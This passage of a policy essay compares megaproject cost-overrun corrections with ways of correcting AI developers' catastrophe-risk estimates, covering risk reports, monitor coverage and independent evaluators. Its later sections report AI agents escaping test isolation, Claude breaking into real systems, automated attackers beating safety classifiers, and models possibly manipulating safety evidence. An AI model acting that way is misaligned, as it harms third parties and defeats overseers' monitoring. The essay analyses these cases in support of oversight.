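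A fixed uplift may also lead officials to reject good projects. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014), in *Should We Build More Large Dams?*, put the uplift needed for large dams at 99 per cent. If a dam's forecast benefits are 1.8 times its forecast costs, this uplift reduces its benefit-cost ratio to about 0.9, and the dam fails the appraisal. Suppose the dam would have cost 50 per cent more than forecast and produced 20 per cent more benefits. Its true ratio is 1.44, so it would have been worth building.

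Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022), in *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting*, tested the effect of reference class forecasting on 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects built between 1975 and 2015. They found that the benefits lost by rejecting good projects would have exceeded the losses avoided by stopping bad ones. Errors in the projects' estimated net value were closely related to errors in benefits and only weakly related to errors in costs, so a correction for costs alone misses the main source of error.

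Related work suggests that benefits often exceeded expectations. *The Economic Performance of Hydropower Dams Supported by the World Bank Group* (2021) reports that 70 per cent of the projects overran their budgets, yet the portfolio had produced net benefits of over half a trillion dollars by 2016. *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) examines the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that planners who underestimate difficulties also underestimate their ability to solve them. It reports that three quarters of the projects did better than anticipated, and that going ahead without knowing the difficulties gained $11.3 billion on the successes and lost $2.3 billion on the failures.

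These results are a good reason to correct estimates of benefits as well as costs, and to raise the benefit estimates where the record supports it. They are weaker evidence against uplifts in general. All 57 dams had already passed the World Bank's appraisal, so the sample leaves out the worst proposals. The money for a rejected dam could also have funded something else, so the loss from rejecting it is only the difference between the dam's net benefit and that of the alternative.

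### Changing the incentives

Eliasson writes that few studies have demonstrated an effective remedy. He cites studies of more competitive procurement by Norway's roads agency, Norway's external reviews, and reference-class forecasting in Britain. None of them tests the remedies that deal most directly with strategic reporting, so the case for those remedies is mostly theoretical.

Someone other than the project's managers can hold the contingency, as in Norway and at NASA. Norway's record of keeping projects within the smaller budgets given to managers is encouraging, but it doesn't compare them with similar projects whose managers held all the contingency. Holding contingency separately also doesn't stop a sponsor from understating the base estimate.

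Published track records would discourage understatement by sponsors who expect to propose more projects, but would have little effect on a company set up to build one tram. They also take a long time to become informative, because ten megaprojects can easily take longer than a career and even ten results can leave many dishonest forecasters undetected. Suppose an honest forecaster's P80 budgets overrun 20 per cent of the time and a dishonest one's 50 per cent. If a ministry distrusts anyone with five or more overruns in ten projects, it will wrongly distrust about 3 per cent of honest forecasters but miss 38 per cent of dishonest ones.

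Crude penalties already exist. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report lawsuits over misleading transport forecasts in Australia and the United States, and say these alarmed forecasters around the world, but that doesn't show that forecasts improved. Flyvbjerg's group also recommends incentives for everyone involved to stay on budget, but a sponsor can do that by requesting more money than the project needs, as Odeck and colleagues suspected Norway's roads agency of doing.

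Payment for accuracy avoids this if the formula penalises errors in both directions. To get an honest P80, a ministry could reduce an estimator's fee in proportion to

0.8 × (outturn cost − forecast), if the project costs more than the forecast

0.2 × (forecast − outturn cost), if it costs less

Raising the forecast by £1 cuts the estimator's penalty by 0.8 units if the project costs more than forecast and adds 0.2 units if it costs less. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of exceeding the forecast is 20 per cent, so the estimator does best by reporting the true P80. The formula suits independent estimators, who gain nothing from approval. It would hardly influence a sponsor, because if the penalty were 1 per cent of the weighted error, understating a £160 million project by £60 million would cost only £480,000, far less than most approvals are worth. Managers who control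 the spending should not be on this formula either, because they could make their forecast accurate by spending up to it.

Eliasson would rather change when governments commit to projects. He wants them to explore more projects than they can afford, say publicly that early inclusion is not a promise, and keep a named list of projects just outside the plan, so that everyone can see which ones a cost increase keeps out. In Sweden, each new plan usually drops fewer than a handful of the previous plan's projects. More competition for places in the plan would give sponsors a reason to find cheaper designs, but by Eliasson and Fosgerau's argument it would also increase overruns from selection unless the government waited for better estimates before choosing. In the five-road example, reducing the standard deviation of the estimates from £20 million to £5 million before the choice would reduce the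 expected overrun from 30 to 6 per cent.

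## Finding a reference class for AI developers' risk claims

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, also assess whether those models could cause a catastrophe. Like a tram promoter, a developer knows more about its product than anyone else and benefits from a reassuring assessment. To correct these assessments with a measured uplift, a forecaster would need a reference class that meets three requirements:

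- It contains many past claims with known outcomes.
- The people who made the claims had similar methods and motives.
- The claims were about a similar quantity.

The British railway class does well on all three, with 355 cost estimates and final costs from railway sponsors. An equivalent for AI is much harder to find, because developers rarely give a probability of catastrophe and no catastrophe has happened to compare it with.

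### What developers publish

Many of Anthropic's assessments concern misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts in ways its developer would object to. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a later catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic described the risk from a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in almost the same words.

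The company also rates risk in system cards, the documents it issues with new models. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated a "very low" rating for Claude Fable 5.

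Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the core of its argument on misalignment, which amounts to a formula:

risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

Anthropic applies this to misalignment it already knows about and to kinds it may have missed, but it gives the terms in words rather than numbers. It considers unknown, severe misalignment across a wide range of situations "very unlikely", and thinks any catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. "Very unlikely" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the chance of unmitigated harm is 1 in 250 on the first reading and 1 in 25,000 on the second.

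Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, the company's argument still led to "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. This resembles an uplift that Anthropic applied to its own estimate, but the size of the uplift is unknown.

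Most of the numbers developers publish are test results. For example, thezvi reports that Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, scored 62.8 per cent on a test of its ability to substitute for the company's researchers. OpenAI sorts models by capability, and its *Safety overview* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This rating does not estimate how likely the model is to cause a disaster.

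Some individuals give probabilities. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano is on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks only for himself, and his figure depends on a policy that developers may not follow. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises such figures and argues for examining the pathways and assumptions behind them instead. Either way, a personal forecast can't show how far off a developer's assessment is.

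Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised risk claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. This is true of the verbal ratings, because an analyst can't say whether "very low" was wrong, let alone by what factor.

### Why catastrophe claims can't be scored directly

A numerical claim would be easier to read but still hard to test. If each trial has a probability p of catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

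(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 trials without a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as 3 per cent per trial. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a catastrophe.

If a trial is one advanced model in use for a year, we cannot observe 3 million trials. Conversations are far more numerous, but they aren't independent trials. A billion harmless conversations with a model are weak evidence that it would also be harmless in a rare situation, or that a more capable successor would be.

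Pooling many developers' claims may not reveal even a large error. Suppose developers make 1,000 claims that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million, when the true risk is one in 1,000 each time. On average one catastrophe would follow, but there is a 37 per cent chance of none, in which case the thousandfold error would go unnoticed. A correction factor therefore has to come from rare disasters in other industries or from claims about more common events.

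### Reactors and space shuttles

Nuclear engineers have estimated the probability of rare accidents for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that estimate implies about one melt, but five reactors have had one: Three Mile Island's second unit, Chernobyl's fourth, and three at Fukushima.

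If each melted reactor is counted separately, the estimate was too low by a factor of about five. But the three Fukushima meltdowns had a common cause, and counting them as one accident reduces the factor to three. Even if the study was right, three or more accidents would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

The study also covered only two American designs, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different kind. American reactors have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. The study's figure implies an expected 0.25 over that period and a 22 per cent chance of at least one, so the American record does not refute that figure. Reviewers led by Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, but they could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low.

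This class involves the right kind of quantity, and the claim was specific enough to score. The claimants were also reasonably similar to AI developers, since the study began at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. But reactor engineers could build their estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes, while AI developers have no comparable data on the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

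The space shuttle gives a much larger factor. In his appendix to the 1986 report on the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. NASA went on to lose two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68:

(2 ÷ 135) ÷ (1 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 1,480

Two losses are too few to give a precise rate, so the 95 per cent range for this factor is wide, at roughly 180 to 5,000. Even the low end is far above the reactor figure.

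The managers could not have based their number on the flight record. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger, which was only enough to rule out a risk above about 12 per cent. The managers were also responsible for the programme and wanted it to continue, which makes them a fair comparison for an AI developer. But according to Feynman, the working engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Their factor is 1.5, which could easily be due to chance. So the factor for the same vehicle is 1,480 or 1.5 depending on whose estimate is used, and a forecaster would have to decide which group an AI company's risk assessors resemble.

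### Physical measurements and drug trials

Physicists report a margin of error with each measurement, and better instruments later show how far off the measurement was. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared 27 measurements of the speed of light, made between 1875 and 1958, with the true value. It lay outside the reported 98 per cent range for 11 per cent of the measurements, about 5.5 times the expected 2 per cent.

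These claims are specific and the outcomes are clear. But the physicists had no product to sell, so the class captures honest overconfidence without any motive to understate risk. For AI, the largest errors also matter more than the average one. Alexander Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared past errors with the reported margins of error and found that large errors are much more common than a bell curve implies.

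Suppose the chance of an error larger than x standard errors is e^(−x). An error of more than two standard errors is then about three times as likely as under a bell curve, and an error of more than five is almost 12,000 times as likely. The correction factor therefore depends on how extreme the claim is, and a factor measured on 95 or 98 per cent ranges could be far too small for a claim that a risk is one in a million.

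Drug companies are closer to AI developers in their motives, since both test products they hope to sell. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review of 75 papers, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable results for effectiveness 27 per cent more often than other studies. Some of this gap may be innocent, for example if companies sponsor trials of their most promising drugs.

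Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) made a more direct comparison in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*. For 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, they compared the journal articles with the regulator's reviews. The effects in the journals were 32 per cent larger on average. Journal readers would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had positive results, but the regulator judged 51 per cent positive.

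This comparison uses the regulator's analysis of the companies' own data as the outcome, not the drugs' true effect. More importantly for AI, the companies had measured the effects on hundreds of patients per trial. A sponsor could be much further off about an event that nobody has observed, so 1.3 is a poor guide to the error in catastrophe claims.

### Developers' own tested claims

Developers also make smaller claims that events can contradict within months. These have the right claimants, and several failed in 2026.

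One concerns containment. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The Breakthrough Journal writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but the isolation failed either way.

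Anthropic then checked its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that an outside partner had built cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had access and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into real systems in three cases. Rep. Casar's office later asked whether the company could confirm that these were the only cases.

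The original search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth break-in there, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case as serious. The original count of three was specific enough to check, and it was too low by a factor of 1.3.

The break-ins were also rare, at three in 141,000 transcripts (about 1 in 47,000), so a smaller review could have missed them. Someone who read a random 30,000 of those transcripts would have had about an even chance of finding none.

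The delay is more worrying than the count. Anthropic's case that the risk is low depends partly on noticing misbehaviour, but thezvi points out that the company didn't notice these break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a review. Tests built by an outside partner may have had less monitoring than Anthropic's internal use of its models, so the delay is only indirect evidence against that case. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company told US securities regulators in October that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal deployment either.

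Claims about safeguards have been harder to score. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for 11 months, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on a large set of exchanges with contractors, so the safeguard covered less than an outsider might have assumed. Without the total number of exchanges and an earlier claim about coverage, a correction factor cannot be calculated.

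Where the filters did run, Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for ways past them. Anthropic later built an automated attacker and compared it with the best human submission for each of eight questions and three generations of classifier. The automated attacker won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months. The human results had clearly understated what an attacker could do, but wins and ties don't show by how much, and Anthropic ran the re-test itself.

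In another case, Anthropic corrected the wording of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview three days after publishing it, clarifying that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

Capability claims have had more outside scrutiny. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), where Anthropic argued that the risk was very low. The reviewers found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was weak evidence anyway. They judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

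In November METR went further in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, roughly a doubling of the speed of AI progress. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR found that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The threshold is specific, but METR's measurement is too rough to show whether the models were above it.

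METR's judgement is also a second opinion, not an outcome. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had even less evidence for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, because they worked only from Anthropic's report. A reference class needs a final figure, which agreement between a developer and its reviewers cannot provide.

| Developer's claim or assumption | What emerged later | Specific enough to score? |
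|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents are isolated from one another | About 700 of 1,200 joined an attack | Yes, as true or false |
| Anthropic's test runs have no internet access | Claude broke into real systems in four cases | Yes, as true or false |
| There were three such break-ins | There were four | Yes, with a factor of 1.3 |
| Testers attacked the monitoring system | They attacked one component | Yes, as true or false |
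| Filters block help with biological weapons | They were off for 133 million exchanges | Partly, because coverage was unclear |
| Models are below the early warning threshold | METR thought they had plausibly crossed it | Partly, because the measurement is rough |
| Misalignment risk is "very low" | Anthropic changed the rating to "low" | No |

Only one of the seven gives a numerical factor. The four that were clearly wrong, like the four famous overruns, aren't enough to calculate a failure rate. That would also require a list of all the safety claims that held up, which nobody has published.

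### How far apart the factors are

| Class | Claims with outcomes | Factor | Main difference from AI catastrophe claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant trials | 74 | 1.3 | Companies measured the effect directly |
| Anthropic's count of break-ins | 1 | 1.3 | Counts past events |
| Shuttle engineers | 1 | 1.5 | They had less stake in a low figure |
| Reactor core melts | 1 | 3 to 5 | Engineers knew the failure rates of parts |
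| Speed of light | 27 | 5.5 | Physicists had nothing to sell |
| Shuttle managers | 1 | 1,480 | One vehicle, two losses |

No reference class meets all three requirements. Drug trials and physical measurements provide many claims, but these are about quantities that researchers could measure. Claims about reactors and shuttles concern the right kind of quantity, but there are only one or two for each. AI developers' own past claims come from the right people but include almost no numbers.

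The six factors measure different things. The reactor and shuttle factors multiply a probability, the drug factor multiplies the size of an effect, and the speed-of-light factor compares how often measurements missed. Their average, using 4 for reactors, is about 250, almost entirely because of the shuttle factor, while their median is just under 3. If a developer claimed a catastrophe risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the smallest factor would raise it to about 1 in 77,000 and the largest to about 1 in 68.

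Part of the spread comes from the size of the claimed risks. The shuttle engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 could be too low by a factor of at most 100, while the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 could be too low by a factor of up to 100,000. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a very small probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 10 when it is, the flaw alone contributes a risk of 1 in 10,000. A developer's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 based on that argument would be too low by a factor of at least 100, while an estimate of 1 in 100 would hardly change.

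A single percentage for all AI risk claims would therefore be a judgement about how far to distrust developers, rather than a measured uplift like the one for railways. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that small probabilities deserve larger corrections than moderate ones, especially when the people estimating them want the project to go ahead.

Developers could start building a better reference class with claims about events common enough to observe. Before a test, a company might state that it is 90 per cent sure no agent will reach the internet, or that no attacker will get past a filter within a week. Oxford Global Projects regards 20 as the minimum number for a class. If the developers were well calibrated, about two of 20 such claims would fail, and six or more would fail only about 1 per cent of the time. The claims would also have to be comparable between companies. METR's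 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a start, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same assessment.

The tests would have to stay the same too. OpenAI (2026) changed some of its alignment tests less than three weeks after releasing Astra. It published the model's results on the new versions in an appendix, so readers can compare the old and new results. If a developer replaced the old results instead, its record would have the same problem as a railway project's would if officials reset the budget halfway through construction.

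## Applying these corrections to AI developers' risk figures

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a fixed uplift on AI developers' risk figures, but some researchers have described errors that an uplift might correct. *Dark Speculation* (2025) models the error an analyst makes by not speculating about catastrophes nobody has seen, and warns that an analyst who does speculate may still be overconfident. Proposals for outside checks are more common, but most would have outsiders judge the developer's own argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. A compulsory second estimate, like the Pentagon's, would go further by requiring a separate risk figure.

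Three ways of correcting developers' risk figures are worth testing: multiplying them by a fixed factor, obtaining an independent estimate, and multiplying them by a factor that falls as outsiders verify safeguards. Independent estimates have partial precedents in AI. The other two methods are based on analogies with megaprojects and have no obvious advocate.

### Multiplying the developer's figure

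The simplest correction multiplies a developer's probability by a fixed number, such as 10. This fails for large risks, because ten times 20 per cent is 200 per cent. Multiplying the odds avoids the problem. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

A probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Ten times that is 2.5, which converts back to a probability of

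2.5 ÷ (1 + 2.5) = 0.71

For risks below about 1 per cent, the two methods give almost the same answer. The size of the factor matters far more, and the candidates in the previous section ranged from 1.3 to 1,480. The evidence in that section also suggested that very small probabilities need larger corrections than moderate ones, but neither method provides them.

The flawed-argument formula in Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's *Probing the Improbable* does provide this, by adding the risk that remains if the developer's argument is flawed:

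risk = claimed risk × chance the argument is sound + risk if it is flawed × chance it is flawed

Suppose a developer claims a risk of one in a million. An official thinks the argument has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and that the risk would then be 1 per cent:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The corrected risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. The table applies the same two 1 per cent assumptions to larger claims.

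| Developer's claim | Probability × 10 | Odds × 10 | Allowance for a flawed argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 917 |
| 1% | 10% | 9.2% | 1% |
| 20% | 200% (impossible) | 71% | 19.8% |

The last figure falls slightly because the official assumed that the risk if the developer's argument failed was lower than the risk the developer had already admitted to. The formula is useful only for claims of very low risk.

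A 1 per cent chance of failure is a fair assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is reasonable. In an extreme case described in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far lower than the chance of an arithmetic error.

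The risk if the argument fails is harder to estimate. If that risk and the chance of failure could each be anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the corrected risk could be anything from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 100. The formula is more useful for working out how much a developer has to prove. If the risk after a failure is 1 per cent, a claimed risk of one in a million is credible only if the argument has well under a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing.

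A second argument can help to meet that standard. If two independent arguments both support one in a million and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, and the corrected risk is about 2 in a million. But if half of each argument's chance of failing comes from the same source, such as a test that the model could recognise and behave well on, the corrected risk is about 1 in 20,000. An independent estimate is therefore most valuable if it does not rely on the developer's tests.

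### What a second estimator would need

CAPE, the Pentagon's cost-estimating office, has a legal right to records, and officials must consider its estimate before a program enters development or production. An equivalent for AI would have to start work well before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may arise while only the developer is using the model, and those risks depend partly on how well the developer monitors the model. The estimator would need training records, logs of internal use, incident reports and conversations with staff.

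It is less clear how many people this would take. Anthropic has admitted six researchers from METR. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs as saying that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. CAPE, by contrast, had 157 staff for about 80 major programmes, roughly two each, and they had other duties too. Six people could probably produce a second risk figure if someone else had already collected and checked the data. CAPE's analysts have a database of past costs, but nobody has built an equivalent for AI risk.

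A law would have to stop the developer from choosing, paying or dismissing the independent estimator. Norway's arrangement is a reasonable one to follow, because a ministry with an interest in catching low estimates selects the consultants. The estimator should also record its figure before seeing the developer's, and whoever approves the AI model should have to explain any decision to disregard the estimator's figure.

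Even so, the answer would depend heavily on who or what made the estimate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90 per cent of the researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, with a median of 5 per cent. The models' answers were much closer together, at around 10 per cent, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the models were probably trained on much of the same text. A panel of people is safer than a single estimator. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the combined judgements of 272 experts were broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms.

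### What outsiders do now

Most current arrangements resemble GAO's lighter reviews more than a full independent estimate. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also judge a report to be heavily redacted. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust gained the power in April to request a review, and thezvi notes that it had not used that power for the August report.

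Under the policy, reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive the report with only legally necessary redactions. The company asks them to publish comments on the report's evidence and reasoning, including any disagreements, within 30 days. It does not ask them for their own risk figure. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

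Such a review can still find serious gaps. METR objected that Anthropic's February argument about automated research overlooked the risk from a large acceleration before full automation. A reviewer who checked only the rating, which METR accepted, would have missed the problem.

The closest thing to a full independent estimate is METR's pilot assessment of misalignment risk inside four developers, which covered four weeks in February and March 2026. METR's newer work at Anthropic could go deeper. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its own risk assessments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block publication and can request only narrow redactions, such as customer data and model architecture details.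 METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI's scheme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for models that subvert their own or their successors' controls. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that assessors cannot see the company's internal messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive conversations with staff who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)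 welcomes the choice of assessors but says the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Of these arrangements, only the one in Illinois has legal force. The state's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, developers with revenue above $500 million must pay for an independent compliance audit every year from 2028, and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty would be less than 0.6 per cent of any covered developer's revenue. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer could therefore pass an audit by following a poor method for estimating risk.

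Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, voluntarily committing to an outside auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about February 2027.

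| Arrangement | What outsiders do | Do they make their own risk assessment? | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Comment on evidence and reasoning | Not required | Company policy |
| METR at Anthropic | Examine risks, incidents and practices | Yes | Voluntary, under way |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Examine particular tests, training runs and monitoring | Only on their own topics | Voluntary pilots |
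| Illinois audits | Check that a developer follows its own framework | No | Law signed, audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Check that controls and monitoring work | Not required | Voluntary, methods undecided |

### Reducing the factor for verified safeguards

HM Treasury lets a sponsor reduce its uplift by dealing with known causes of overrun. An AI developer could similarly start with a high correction factor and reduce it by proving that its safeguards work. But the Treasury's method depends on each cause's share of past overruns. There are no past AI catastrophes to estimate such shares from, so any figure for how much of the error is due to poor monitoring, for example, would be invented.

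Verifiers could measure each safeguard directly instead. A monitor prevents harm only where it is running, so

share of attempts caught = share of use covered × detection rate

If a monitor covers 90 per cent of a model's use and detects 95 per cent of harmful attempts there, it catches 85.5 per cent of all harmful attempts and misses 14.5 per cent. A developer that quoted only the detection rate would imply that the monitor misses 5 per cent, when the true figure is nearly three times as high. The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters shows why verifiers should measure coverage from usage logs.

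Developers should get no reduction for plans and written procedures. HM Treasury's hospital received full marks for a site inspection that hadn't happened yet, and a developer could likewise get credit for a monitor it only intended to install. Tests in which independent attackers try to get past the safeguard would be better evidence. If 50 separate attempts all fail, the attackers' true success rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, by the same calculation that gave 3/n for catastrophes. The result would therefore support a detection rate of only 94 per cent, and only against attackers of similar skill.

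The verifier should not depend on the developer for other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By GAO's test of independence, Accenture is a poor choice to decide how far Anthropic's factor should fall.

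Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more suitable role. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring. The Illinois auditors and the accord's evaluators could also check that safeguards are running, which is closer to their job than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

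Anthropic warns that highly capable models might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and could manipulate the evidence, a problem that railways do not have. A verifier would then need records that the model could not alter, and would have to repeat the checks when the model changed.

### Objections to transferring the method

The lack of outcome data is the most serious objection, because nobody can show that a factor of 10 is better than 3 or 300. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar complaint by arguing that people often have to decide about risk with imprecise and contested probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good defence of using expert judgement, but it doesn't justify any particular factor. An official who chooses 10 should call it a policy decision and publish the reasons.

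AI systems also change faster than people can gather evidence about them. Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July, and METR's review of its section on automated research appeared in November, about four months after that date. A correction could still outlast a model if it were based on the habits of the people making the estimates. The short-term, testable claims suggested in the previous section would help to show whether those habits are stable.

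A numerical correction factor can look more precise than it is. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that AI models imitating experts gave probabilities within 6 per cent of human experts' on average. The resulting estimates of total risk may still be systematically too low, because small errors compound when a model multiplies many inputs. If five inputs are each 15 per cent too low, their product is 56 per cent too low. Publishing a range and rounding to the nearest power of ten would show the uncertainty, although whoever decides on a licence would still have to turn the range into a yes or no.

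Developers who knew the correction factor could also lower their risk estimates to offset it, as project sponsors can with cost estimates. The flawed-argument formula is much less vulnerable to this. In the earlier example, lowering the claimed risk from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the corrected risk by only about 1 per cent. The developer would instead argue that its reasoning was less likely to be flawed, so an outsider would have to set the probability of a flaw.

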